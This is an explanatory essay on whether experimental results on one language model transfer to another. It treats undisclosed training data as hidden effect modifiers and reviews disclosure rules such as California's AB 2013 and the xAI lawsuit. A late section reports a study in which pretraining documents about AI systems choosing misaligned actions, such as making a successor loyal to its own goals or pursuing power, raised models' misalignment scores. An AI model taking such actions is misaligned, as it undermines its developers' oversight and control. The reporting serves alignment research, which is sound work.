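# Undisclosed training data and methods as unmeasured effect modifiers in AI research

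## What must be known before a result from one AI model can be applied to another?

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is in a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built on such models. Researchers test the models much as medical researchers test drugs. They change something, for example by rewording a question or adding a round of training, and measure the effect on the output. They usually hope the result will also hold for models they didn't test, such as a competitor's product or a system a hospital has just bought. Statisticians use the term transport for applying an effect measured in one population to another that may respond differently. The source is the set of models in which the effect was measured, and the target is the model or models to which someone wants to apply it.

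Medicine has long had the same problem in applying trial results to other patients. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, cite many surveys in which trial participants differed from the patients doctors see in practice. A doctor can ask a patient's age, but the corresponding facts about a language model concern its training. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, observe that this information has become scarcer as models have become competing products. Only some of the missing facts affect a given result, and statistical work on transportability gives exact conditions for identifying which ones.

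### Kinds of model and stages of training

Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as a system that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The developer keeps the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and usually also withholds most details of training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. With the weights, the accompanying code and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the pieces the model handles), a researcher can run the model on any input and see every probability it assigns. The developer may still keep the training data secret.

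A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For example, the Allen Institute for AI released every stage, checkpoint and data point for Olmo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). More recent examples are the model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), whose training datasets are all public, and the one described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), whose developers released checkpoints from every major stage. Of the 41 selected releases in the audit *What Carries Forward?* (2026), 27 offered weights but limited access to anything else from development, and 14 gave substantial access to training code and data resources.

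Developers train a model in successive stages. In pretraining, it learns from broad text, which for Olmo 3 was up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or word pieces. Mid-training continues on a smaller, curated mixture, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning in that mixture to prepare the model for post-training, which tunes a model for instructions, preferences or rewards. The main Olmo 3 models were post-trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and last by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs such as correct solutions.

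Two models can share their pretraining and differ in everything after it. The Olmo team used one base model to make a version that reasons at length before it answers, a version that answers directly, and a version that went straight to reinforcement learning. Outsiders can trace where such differences arise only if the developer has kept and published the model from the stages in between. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six open-weight models before and after post-training, but could follow the change stage by stage in only three, two from the OLMo series and one from Apertus.

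### Effects, and the properties that change them

An effect is usually defined as the difference between two outcomes, only one of which normally occurs. Let Y(1) be the outcome a model would show with an intervention, and Y(0) the outcome it would show without it. These are the model's potential outcomes, and the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, explain that nobody can see this difference in one person, because the same person cannot both take and not take an umbrella on the same occasion. Researchers therefore estimate averages over groups. An open-weight model is easier to study because a researcher can copy it, train one copy, leave the other alone and put the same questions to both. Apart from randomness in training and sampling, the comparison shows the effect in that single model.

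A hypothetical safety fine-tune gives a model a short round of extra training to make it refuse harmful requests. The outcome Y is harmful compliance, the percentage of harmful requests that the model carries out. The fine-tune cuts Y by 20 percentage points in models with a hidden trait U and by 4 points in models without it (effects of −20 and −4). These numbers are invented. U could be any fixed result of training, such as the effect of pretraining on a corpus with many written refusals.

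U is an effect modifier: a property of a model that changes the size or sign of an intervention's effect. For a trait that is either present or absent, the definition comes down to an inequality,

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U = 1] ≠ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U = 0],

where E stands for an average and the vertical bar for "among models with". Ettinger and colleagues mention a real candidate: mid-training data that already contains the test questions, which can make spurious rewards as effective as true ones in reinforcement learning.

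Effect modification differs from confounding, which Igelström and colleagues define as a bias that arises when the treatment and the outcome share an uncontrolled cause. Suppose that, instead of running an experiment, a researcher compares products whose developers applied a safety fine-tune with products whose developers did not. Cautious developers may also filter their pretraining data, and the filtering may itself lower compliance. The researcher would then attribute the filter's effect to the fine-tune. Random assignment removes this problem, as does comparing two copies of one model, only one of which has been fine-tuned.

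Neither of them removes effect modification, because it is a difference in how models respond, not a flaw in the comparison. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* illustrates it with an exposure that triples the rate of an outcome in men but multiplies it by only 1.5 in women. A perfectly conducted study of men would find that the rate triples, but that figure would be wrong for women.

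Some factors also change the outcome without changing the treatment's effect. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, gives a numerical example in which a treatment raises the average outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The second group's baseline is 10 higher, but the treatment adds 5 in both groups. On the difference scale, group membership is therefore only a baseline factor. On the ratio scale it is an effect modifier, because the treatment doubles the outcome in the first group and multiplies it by about 1.33 in the second.

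The reverse can also happen. If compliance in the hypothetical models starts at 40 percent with U and 8 percent without, and the fine-tune lowers it to 20 and 4 percent, the difference is five times as large in models with U. The ratio is the same, since compliance halves in both.

So whether a training choice counts as a modifier depends partly on how one expresses the effect. Igelström and colleagues note that if the intervention and the other factor both influence the outcome, there will be modification on at least one of the two scales. Therefore, if a fine-tune changes harmful compliance, any training choice that also changes it modifies the fine-tune's effect on at least one scale.

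The choice of scale has practical consequences. A researcher can measure a closed model's compliance through its interface without being able to fine-tune it. If the fine-tune halves compliance in every model, the researcher can predict the result by halving the measured figure, whatever the value of U. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (2022) considers a similar setting, in which the target population has only ever had the control treatment and the key assumption is that relative effects carry over. That assumption needs its own defence, and it can hold for compliance but fail for refusals. In the invented figures, refusals rise from 60 to 80 percent in models with U, a factor of 1.33, and from 92 to 96 percent in the others, a factor of 1.04. Bulbulia recommends using differences for most policy purposes because they translate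 directly into levels of the outcome.

### The conditions for transport

*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (Asiaee, Pal and Huling, 2026) states the usual conditions. S records whether a model belongs to the source or the target, and X is everything researchers have measured about the models beforehand, such as size or release date.

The experiment must first be internally valid, meaning that it gives the right answer for the source models. Among models with the same X, the intervention must be assigned at random, and each model's probability of receiving it must be strictly between 0 and 1. The intervention must also be well defined. If "the safety fine-tune" means one recipe for small models and another for large ones, the measured effect is an average of two different effects.

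The second condition is selection ignorability, which in symbols reads

Y(a) ⊥ S | X, for a = 0 and a = 1.

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Among models that share the same X, knowing whether a model belongs to the source or the target must provide no further information about how it would behave with or without the fine-tune. X has to include every property that both affects the outcome and differs in distribution between source and target. Dahabreh and colleagues call their version of this condition strong and untestable. The condition can't be tested for a closed model because the test would require the outcome of the fine-tune in the target, which nobody has.

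The remaining condition, overlap, requires P(S = source | X) > 0 for every X that occurs in the target, so each kind of model in the target must have some chance of appearing in the source. An experiment on small models alone does not measure the effect in large ones, and extrapolating from small models to large ones requires an extra assumption.

Under these conditions the effect in the target is

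τ* = E[τ(X) | S = target].

τ* (tau-star) is the average effect in the target, which the researcher wants to know. τ(X) is the average effect among source models with a given X, obtained from the experiment. E[… | S = target] averages those effects over the values of X in the proportions in which they occur in the target. To derive this, we can divide the target into groups of models with equal X. The average effect in the target is then the average of the group effects, weighted by group size. Under selection ignorability, the unknown target effect in each group equals the known source effect, so we can substitute the source effect. Overlap ensures that there is a known effect to substitute.

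The condition Y(a) ⊥ S | X is stronger than the average effect requires, because it also requires the baselines to match. Dahabreh and colleagues show that only the difference between the potential outcomes has to match. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) uses the same weaker condition to transport an effect from any one of several trials. Under this condition, factors that shift only the baseline can stay unmeasured. The formula then gives the size of the cut in compliance but not the level that remains, although a researcher could measure a closed model's baseline through the interface and subtract the cut.

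According to Dahabreh and colleagues, a trial's result can be transported to a target population that includes people excluded by the trial's entry rules only if the excluding property is irrelevant once the other variables are known. This may be the case when a trial recruited only in certain places. Experiments that alter a model's weights require access to those weights, which excludes every closed model. A researcher who applies the result to a closed model is therefore assuming that being closed, and any training practices that go with it, do not change the effect beyond what X already covers.

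### The same idea as a diagram

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, derived the same kind of formula using causal diagrams. They complain that the literature on generalisation mostly describes what may go wrong and rarely states the assumptions under which a result does carry over. They use selection diagrams to state these assumptions.

Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York City, where the average age is higher. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the New York result is the Los Angeles result at each age, averaged over the ages of New Yorkers. With A for the treatment and X for age, to match the letters above,

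P*(y | do(a)) = Σₓ P(y | do(a), x) P*(x).

P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. The expression do(a) means that an experimenter sets the treatment to a, and Σₓ adds up the terms for all ages. The first factor comes from the trial and the second from ordinary population data in New York.

In the diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, here from age and from treatment to the outcome. The analyst adds a square node, S, for each mechanism that may differ between the two populations and draws an arrow from it to the variable that mechanism affects. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), Bareinboim and Pearl describe these nodes as representing unobserved factors that could produce the differences. In the two-city example, S points to age but not to the outcome, because the analyst assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both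 cities. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if holding it fixed blocks every path from S to the outcome once the experimenter controls the treatment. The formula applies whenever researchers have measured such a set before treatment.

For the hypothetical fine-tune, the diagram is S → U → Y ← A. The source and target models may differ in U, and U alters the response. If U is recorded for all the models, it is S-admissible and the result can be transported. If U is hidden, no measured variable in the diagram can block the path from S to Y. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that a difference in which models get the treatment can be ignored, because randomisation overrides it. For example, developers of the target models may apply safety tuning more often than developers of the source models, which puts an S node at A but doesn't prevent transport. A researcher who has no idea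 where two models differ must draw an S node at every variable, and then an experiment on one model provides no information about the other.

Another of their examples is close to the situation in AI. Nobody has measured age in either city. Researchers have only language proficiency scores, which correlate with age but don't affect the treatment or the outcome, and these scores differ between the cities. The ages may be the same, with New Yorkers acquiring the language younger, in which case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If the ages differ, it may not. The data fit both explanations, but each requires a different formula. Benchmark scores can be related to an undisclosed corpus in the same way that proficiency is related to age. A difference in scores between two models need not reflect a difference in the trait that alters the effect, and equal scores do not establish that the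 trait is equal.

### Prompts, models and the single target

The unit in a drug trial is the patient, but in an experiment on language models it could be the prompt or the model. Prompts vary within a model. For example, some harmful requests concern weapons and others fraud, and a fine-tune may work better on one kind. This effect modification is manageable because the researcher can read the prompts, sort them and reweight them to resemble those that the target model will receive. The training corpus, however, is the same for every prompt put to a model, so testing one model on ten thousand prompts gives a precise figure for that model but only one observation for any question about corpora.

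The nearest well-studied parallel is a psychology experiment repeated at many laboratories, where the laboratories correspond to models and the participants to prompts. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 such studies from 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses. They predicted the result at one site from the result at another, adjusting for participants' age, gender, education and similar traits. Although the laboratories had followed common protocols as closely as they could, the prediction intervals missed the result at the target site more often than they should have, so something besides the recorded traits differed between sites. These unexplained differences were often smaller than the measured ones when both were put on a standard scale. The evidence concerns people and applies to language models only by analogy, but it is some reason to doubt that matching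 the prompts is enough to make two models comparable.

In a study of a closed product, the unit is larger than the language model. Michaelov and colleagues list hidden system prompts (instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text), output filters and web search among the parts that may surround the model. An outsider cannot separate the influence of these parts from the model's own, and any of them, as a property of the whole system, could be U.

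The transport formula averages over the distribution of U in the target, so its meaning changes when the target is a single model. Across many models, a statement such as "25 percent have U" describes a real frequency. A single model either has U or lacks it, so U has one unknown value and the effect is either τ(1) or τ(0). Someone may still assign a 25 percent probability to the model having U, but that is a degree of belief about a settled fact. The average computed from that probability may be a sensible basis for a bet, but it will not be the effect the model shows.

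### The term that disclosure would fill

Suppose now that 80 percent of the tested models have U. The average cut in the experiment is

0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 4 = 16.8 points.

In the target population, say all the models for which some regulator is responsible, 25 percent have U. There the average cut is

0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8 points.

The experiment was sound, and 16.8 is the correct figure for the models it tested, but the same fine-tune has less than half that effect in the target population.

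| Models (hypothetical) | Share with U | Average cut in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Tested models | 80% | 16.8 points |
| Target population | 25% | 8 points |
| One target model that has U | all | 20 points |
| One target model that lacks U | none | 4 points |

Neither average describes any individual model. A hospital that buys one closed model expecting a 16.8-point cut will get a cut of either 20 points or 4.

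With U as the only relevant property, the transport formula becomes

τ* = τ(1) × p + τ(0) × (1 − p),

where τ(1) = 20, τ(0) = 4 and p = P(U = 1 | S = target) is the share of the target that has U. For a single model p is 1 or 0. If the target's developer does not disclose U, p is the term that stays blank, and without it the formula gives only a range, from 4 points to 20.

Whether p is the only unknown depends on the source. If the tested models are fully open, a researcher can look up which of them have U and estimate τ(1) and τ(0) separately. If they are open-weight models with secret training data, the researcher has only the average of 16.8 and individual results that cluster around 20 and around 4. The clusters suggest that something divides the models but do not identify it, so the researcher could not tell which figure applies to a new model even if its developer published the whole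 corpus. Experiments on additional open models, with their training data on record, can provide estimates of the two effects and make them more precise, but they cannot provide p, because p is a property of the target.

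## What do developers disclose about training, and what does the law make them disclose?

Whether a closed model has a trait that changes a fine-tune's effect depends on how it was trained, which its developer can look up but outsiders mostly cannot. Some developers disclose such information voluntarily. The European Union and California also require public summaries of training data, chiefly for copyright holders, privacy regulators and consumers. Anyone who wants to transport a result to a closed model has to rely on whatever these disclosures contain.

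### The facts that transport might need

Seven kinds of information about training could plausibly bear on how a model responds to an intervention:

- the composition of the pretraining corpus, meaning the shares of code, web pages, books and different languages, and whether it contains questions later used to test the model (contamination);
- filtering, or what the developer removed and by what rule, since removing texts about weapons, for example, may leave a safety fine-tune with less to suppress;
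- synthetic data, which is text generated by models, with its amount and subjects;
- the mid-training mixture;
- preference and reward data, which determine the answers that post-training encourages;
- distillation, or training on another model's outputs, which may pass on some of that model's habits;
- version history, or which of these things changed between one release and the next.

A researcher can answer most of these questions about a fully open model, such as Olmo 3, by inspecting the released data. Developers of commercial models usually publish a system card or model card instead, which mainly reports how the model performed in tests. Lawyers for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, cited the card for Grok 4 Fast as the sort of information users want in a court filing, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). According to the filing, xAI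 tests whether its models show political bias and how they fare when someone asks for a wrong answer.

Results like these describe the model as sold, so they are values of Y(0), which researchers can often measure through the interface anyway. Developers write far less about training. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of Open Future, who observed that some companies had published only a paragraph or two about training data with their other model documentation.

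### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' disclosure on 100 indicators, each specifying what a company must publish to satisfy it. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that go into a model, and 20 of those concern data. Twelve cover how the company acquired its data, three cover how it processed the data, and five cover properties such as size, language and subject. For each method of acquiring data, such as licensing or generating it, one indicator requires the company to name its top five sources. The remaining 66 indicators cover the model itself and what happens after its release.

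The team contacted 23 companies. Seven of the 13 it scored prepared their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team collected public information, using an AI agent to find documents and checking each item by hand.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM received 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each received 14. This edition dates from December 2025, and *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) still cited it at the end of October 2026.

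Some of the fall comes from changes in the measurement. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team revised the indicators for the first time and raised the standard for several. The 2025 edition also added four new companies, which all scored low: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them the average would have been about 49. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025, with Meta falling by 29 points and Mistral by 37.

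The total score is a poor guide to whether a result can be transported to a company's models, because a company gets as much credit for explaining its usage policy as for describing its corpus. The results on data are more relevant, and Stanford CRFM reports that companies tend to score poorly on both the acquisition and the properties of data. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. This gap matters more than most because such overlap, known as contamination, is one of the few effect modifiers for which the Olmo 3 team named a mechanism.

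Six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) earned no points for basic information about the model, a category that includes its size and architecture. A researcher who finds that a fine-tune works better on large models than on small ones can't tell from official information how large these companies' models are.

Developers that release their model weights do not necessarily disclose more about their data. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but only because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the closed developers' average of about 35.

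Blankvoort and colleagues write that developers became more secretive to gain an advantage over competitors and to avoid liability. Orr writes that copyright suits have also given companies a reason to say little about how they assemble their data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion. They do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest.

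### The European summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026.

The largest developers did not comply during that year. Blankvoort and colleagues developed a framework for grading the summaries, based on research and standards for software quality management. By 4 March 2026 they had found five summaries to assess. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which received top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. The researchers found none from any leading developer and name OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that had not published one.

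They argue that if small teams can write an adequate summary, well-funded laboratories can too. This is persuasive about the workload. But small open-source teams have less to lose by publishing, and some, such as the Apertus team, have released their training data itself. Summaries would be most useful for the commercial models that lacked them in March.

The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. That October, Orr described early compliance with the European and Californian laws as broad and vague at best. Orr's example is OpenAI's Californian disclosure, so the judgement is better supported for California than for Europe.

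### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their own websites before offering a system to Californians. It covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out its 12 topics:

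1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the data serve the system's purpose;
3. how many data points there are;
4. what kinds of data they are;
5. whether they include material under copyright or other intellectual property rights, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
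9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them;
10. when the developer collected them, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used them;
12. whether development involved synthetic data.

Developers may give dataset sizes as ranges, and may estimate them for datasets that keep changing. The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, for operating aircraft, or for national security and defence when only a federal body can use them. It has no general exemption for open-weight models or small companies. It sets no penalty of its own, and a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

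Several leading developers have published the training-data summaries required by California law. They include Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the legal research institute LawAI, and xAI, which posted one as a precaution while challenging the law. In its summary, OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems together. xAI told the court that its own summary was limited and revealed no trade secrets.

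### What a full answer would leave open

A developer could answer all 12 questions truthfully and still leave most of the facts that transport might need unknown.

| Fact | Nearest requirement in AB 2013 | What a truthful answer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus composition | Sources, kinds of data, number of data points | The share of each kind; whether test questions are present |
| Filtering | Whether and why the developer processed the data | The rule, and what it removed |
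| Synthetic data | Whether development involved any | The amount, the subjects and the model that wrote it |
| Mid-training mixture | When the developer first used the data | Which data belonged to which stage, and in what proportions |
| Preference and reward data | The same general questions as for other datasets | Which answers earned a reward |
| Distillation | No separate question; possibly the one on synthetic data | Which model supplied the outputs |
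| Version history | A posting before each substantial update | Smaller updates; how the mixture changed |

To learn whether a model has the hypothetical trait U, which results from pretraining on many written refusals, a researcher would need to know roughly how many refusals the corpus contained. A developer complies with the question about sources by listing "publicly available internet data", but refusals could be common or rare in such data. The web portion of a corpus also depends on choices the summary omits. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and Orr points out that outsiders don't know how these select pages. Research that Orr cites suggests such choices can favour older, well-linked institutional sites in English.

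Orr also wants developers to explain why they made these decisions, because people harmed by a dataset need reasons they can contest. A researcher transporting a result doesn't need the reasons, because two developers who apply the same filter to the same text get the same corpus, whether their aim was safety or avoiding a lawsuit. The researcher needs the filter rule or, better, a count of what it removed.

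Yes-or-no questions can still be useful, but researchers usually learn more from a "no" than from a "yes". In another invented example, suppose a safety fine-tune cuts harmful compliance by 4 points in a model trained without synthetic text, and by a further 4 points for every 10 percent of the training text that is synthetic. If the developer reports using none, the predicted cut is 4 points. If the developer reports using some, the researcher can predict only that the cut will be more than 4 points, since a share of 5 percent would give a cut of 6 points and a share of 40 percent a cut of 20. OpenAI lists synthetic data in its summary, but the published descriptions of that summary give no amount.

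The most promising entry is the collection period, because it can sometimes rule out contamination. If a developer stopped collecting all its training data in June and someone wrote a new set of test questions in September, the model cannot have learned those questions in training. A researcher would then know the exact value of a plausible effect modifier. This reasoning holds only if the summary gives an end date for the particular model, covering post-training as well as pretraining, and if the test's authors did not adapt their questions from older public material. If collection ended after the questions were published, the developer may or may not have collected them. The start date that OpenAI gives, around 2018, does not help rule out contamination.

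If a company describes all its systems in one summary, a researcher comparing two of its models that differ in U can't learn from the summary how they differ. AB 2013 requires a posting for each substantial update, meaning one that materially changes what a system does or how well it performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning. Complying with a separate summary for each version would therefore be more useful, although these summaries would still miss changes that a developer never announces or considers too small to count.

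Disclosures under AB 2013 can supply the value of a plausible modifier, mainly when a developer reports that it did not use some kind of data or gives a firm end date for collection. They can also reveal coarse differences between companies, such as whether each trains on its users' conversations. They give no proportions, however, and for most of the seven facts the value of the modifier would be a proportion or a rule. The European summary also concerns the content of the data, so a developer could describe that content well without disclosing the order of training stages or the rules by which it rewarded answers.

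### xAI's case against the Californian law

A federal appeal may determine how much detail California can require developers to disclose. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, and on 16 January 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend enforcement while the case continues.

xAI's property argument begins with the value of data. Its lawyers contend that what separates one company's model from another's depends largely on the data each has acquired. They give the example of a legal model. Most developers might train it on court websites, while one might add less obvious sources or collect briefs on common legal questions, and that developer's model would then perform better. Rivals who learned the sources, the size of the datasets or the cleaning methods could copy the advantage. American law protects such information as a trade secret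 if it is valuable because others don't know it and the owner has tried to keep it secret. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and xAI argues that forced publication takes a trade secret entirely, because the right to keep others out is the whole of what the owner has.

xAI's other claims concern speech and clarity. It argues that the law forces it to speak about its products, contrary to the First Amendment, and that the court should apply strict scrutiny, under which the state would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. In xAI's view the fit is poor, because consumers want to know how well a model works and only competitors could use details of the datasets. It also calls the law unconstitutionally vague, since the statute defines neither "dataset" nor how high-level a summary may be.

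The property argument matters outside the courtroom because in it a developer asserts that undisclosed data make models behave differently. The assertion is limited evidence, since xAI had a legal motive to stress the value of its data and relied on declarations, not published experiments. Its claim is also about how well models perform, not how they respond to an intervention. But if xAI is right about performance, its datasets modify the effect of any intervention that also changes performance, on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both.

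California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which help people decide whether to use it. Bonta told the appeal court that this is "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts generally review rules on commercial speech less strictly. The state also argues that the information helps people see where a system's biases might come from, that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state with a brief that argues for a relaxed standard of review for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, according to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

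Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, the less demanding test. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that, on the property claim, he accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's pleading too general to succeed. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

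xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, which heard argument on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The climate decision was probably the one the court had issued on 9 November, in which California won only in part. As Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains, the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that the requirements to report supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risks probably violate the First Amendment. The state did not have an entirely easy hearing in the xAI case either,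 since Judge Danielle Forrest asked its lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the duty to publish summaries remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a ruling would leave the constitutional claims undecided. But Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), who filed a brief supporting the state, warn in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that a victory for xAI on free speech would provide a model for attacking other AI transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

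Even if California wins, developers' summaries might not become more useful. The state defends the law partly by arguing that it requires only general descriptions, which seldom give the value of an effect modifier. Researchers could fill in far more of the transport formula if a legislature required developers to disclose the share of each source, the filtering rules and the mixture used at each stage. But xAI's trade-secret argument is strongest for those details, unless developers could give them to evaluators in confidence instead of publishing them.

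## Do undisclosed training choices change what an experiment finds?

Undisclosed training choices affect whether a finding carries over to other models only if they change how a model responds to an intervention. Researchers can test this directly in models they train themselves or whose training they can inspect. The best-controlled evidence comes from a study that varied one kind of text in the pretraining corpus. A longer dispute over why meaningless rewards improve some models and not others shows how hard it is to identify the responsible choice when the models differ in many ways at once.

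### Text about AI in the pretraining corpus

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave worse. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, all pretrained on 500 billion tokens and then mid-trained on 50 billion more. The baseline was trained on ordinary web text. For the second model, the researchers removed documents about AI or hostile non-human intelligences, roughly 9 percent of the pretraining data, and repeated the remaining documents to fill the gap. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of all tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems chose the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

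Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the baseline model scored 45 percent before any post-training. The filtered model scored 31 percent, the model with added misaligned examples 51 percent, and the model with added aligned examples 9 percent.

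The researchers had written the synthetic documents around these same questions, so the drop to 9 percent could partly reflect training tailored to the test. But they wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks, and on these the aligned examples still lowered the score from 40 to 6 percent. The misaligned examples left the score on the textbook questions at 40 percent. Each condition had a single training run, because one run takes about 20,000 hours on an advanced graphics processor. The reported error bars therefore cover only variation between prompt wordings. A drop of more than 30 points on both sets of questions is unlikely to come from chance variation between training runs, but a rise of 6 points on one set could.

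The models that scored 9 and 51 percent could have almost identical disclosures under California's law, since both were trained on public web text and a small amount of synthetic data. The scores also depend on when the documents are added. For some models, Tice and colleagues added documents only in mid-training or in a short final round of pretraining. Before post-training, this changed the scores more than spreading documents throughout pretraining did, even though spreading them used about ten times as much synthetic text.

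### A shifted baseline or a changed effect?

If post-training is the intervention being studied, the scores so far are all values of Y(0), the outcome without it. They show that the corpus shifts the baseline. Testing whether the corpus also modifies the effect of post-training requires comparing each model before and after post-training.

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Both sets included safety examples. The table shows the scores on the article questions. The scores after post-training come from tests in which a system prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, so the changes include any effect of that prompt.

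| Documents added in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45% | 34% | −11 points |
| Aligned AI behaviour | 9% | 9% | none |
| Misaligned AI behaviour | 51% | between 9% and 34% | a fall of more than 17 points |

The corpus modified the effect on the difference scale. In the first two rows, though, this is mostly because a score of 9 percent can't fall by 11 points. On the ratio scale, the baseline model kept 76 percent of its earlier score. If the aligned-example model had kept the same proportion, its score would have fallen from 9 percent to about 7, close to what the researchers observed. Their different starting scores could account for most of the contrast between these two models.

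The choice of scale can't explain the result for the model with misaligned examples. That model scored 6 points above the baseline model before post-training and below it afterwards, with or without the system prompt. If post-training had the same effect on both models on the difference scale, the ratio scale or any other scale that preserves order, the model that started higher would have stayed higher. The added documents therefore changed the effect of post-training, unless the original 6-point gap arose by chance because each model was trained only once. Chance is a real possibility, since the gap did not appear on the textbook questions.

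Tice and colleagues suggest, based on earlier work, that more exposure to an unwanted behaviour may make it easier to train out of a model. They also report that post-training slightly raised the score of the aligned-example model in some settings. They attribute the rise to a mismatch between the safety examples, which mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, and the test, which concerned deception and the pursuit of power. If post-training lowered the score of one model and raised that of another, its effect would differ between them on every such scale, but the rise was small. The study is therefore strong evidence that undisclosed training text shifts a baseline, and weaker evidence that it modifies the effect of later training.

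### Rewards that carry no information

The clearest disagreement between models over the effect of an intervention comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In the usual procedure a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A common training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer with the others in its group:

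Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s.

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, their values of A are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training makes the tokens in an answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In 2025 a team led by Rulin Shao trained models by rewarding answers at random instead of for being correct. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that Alibaba's Qwen-Math models still made large gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Several other model families did not improve nearly as much.

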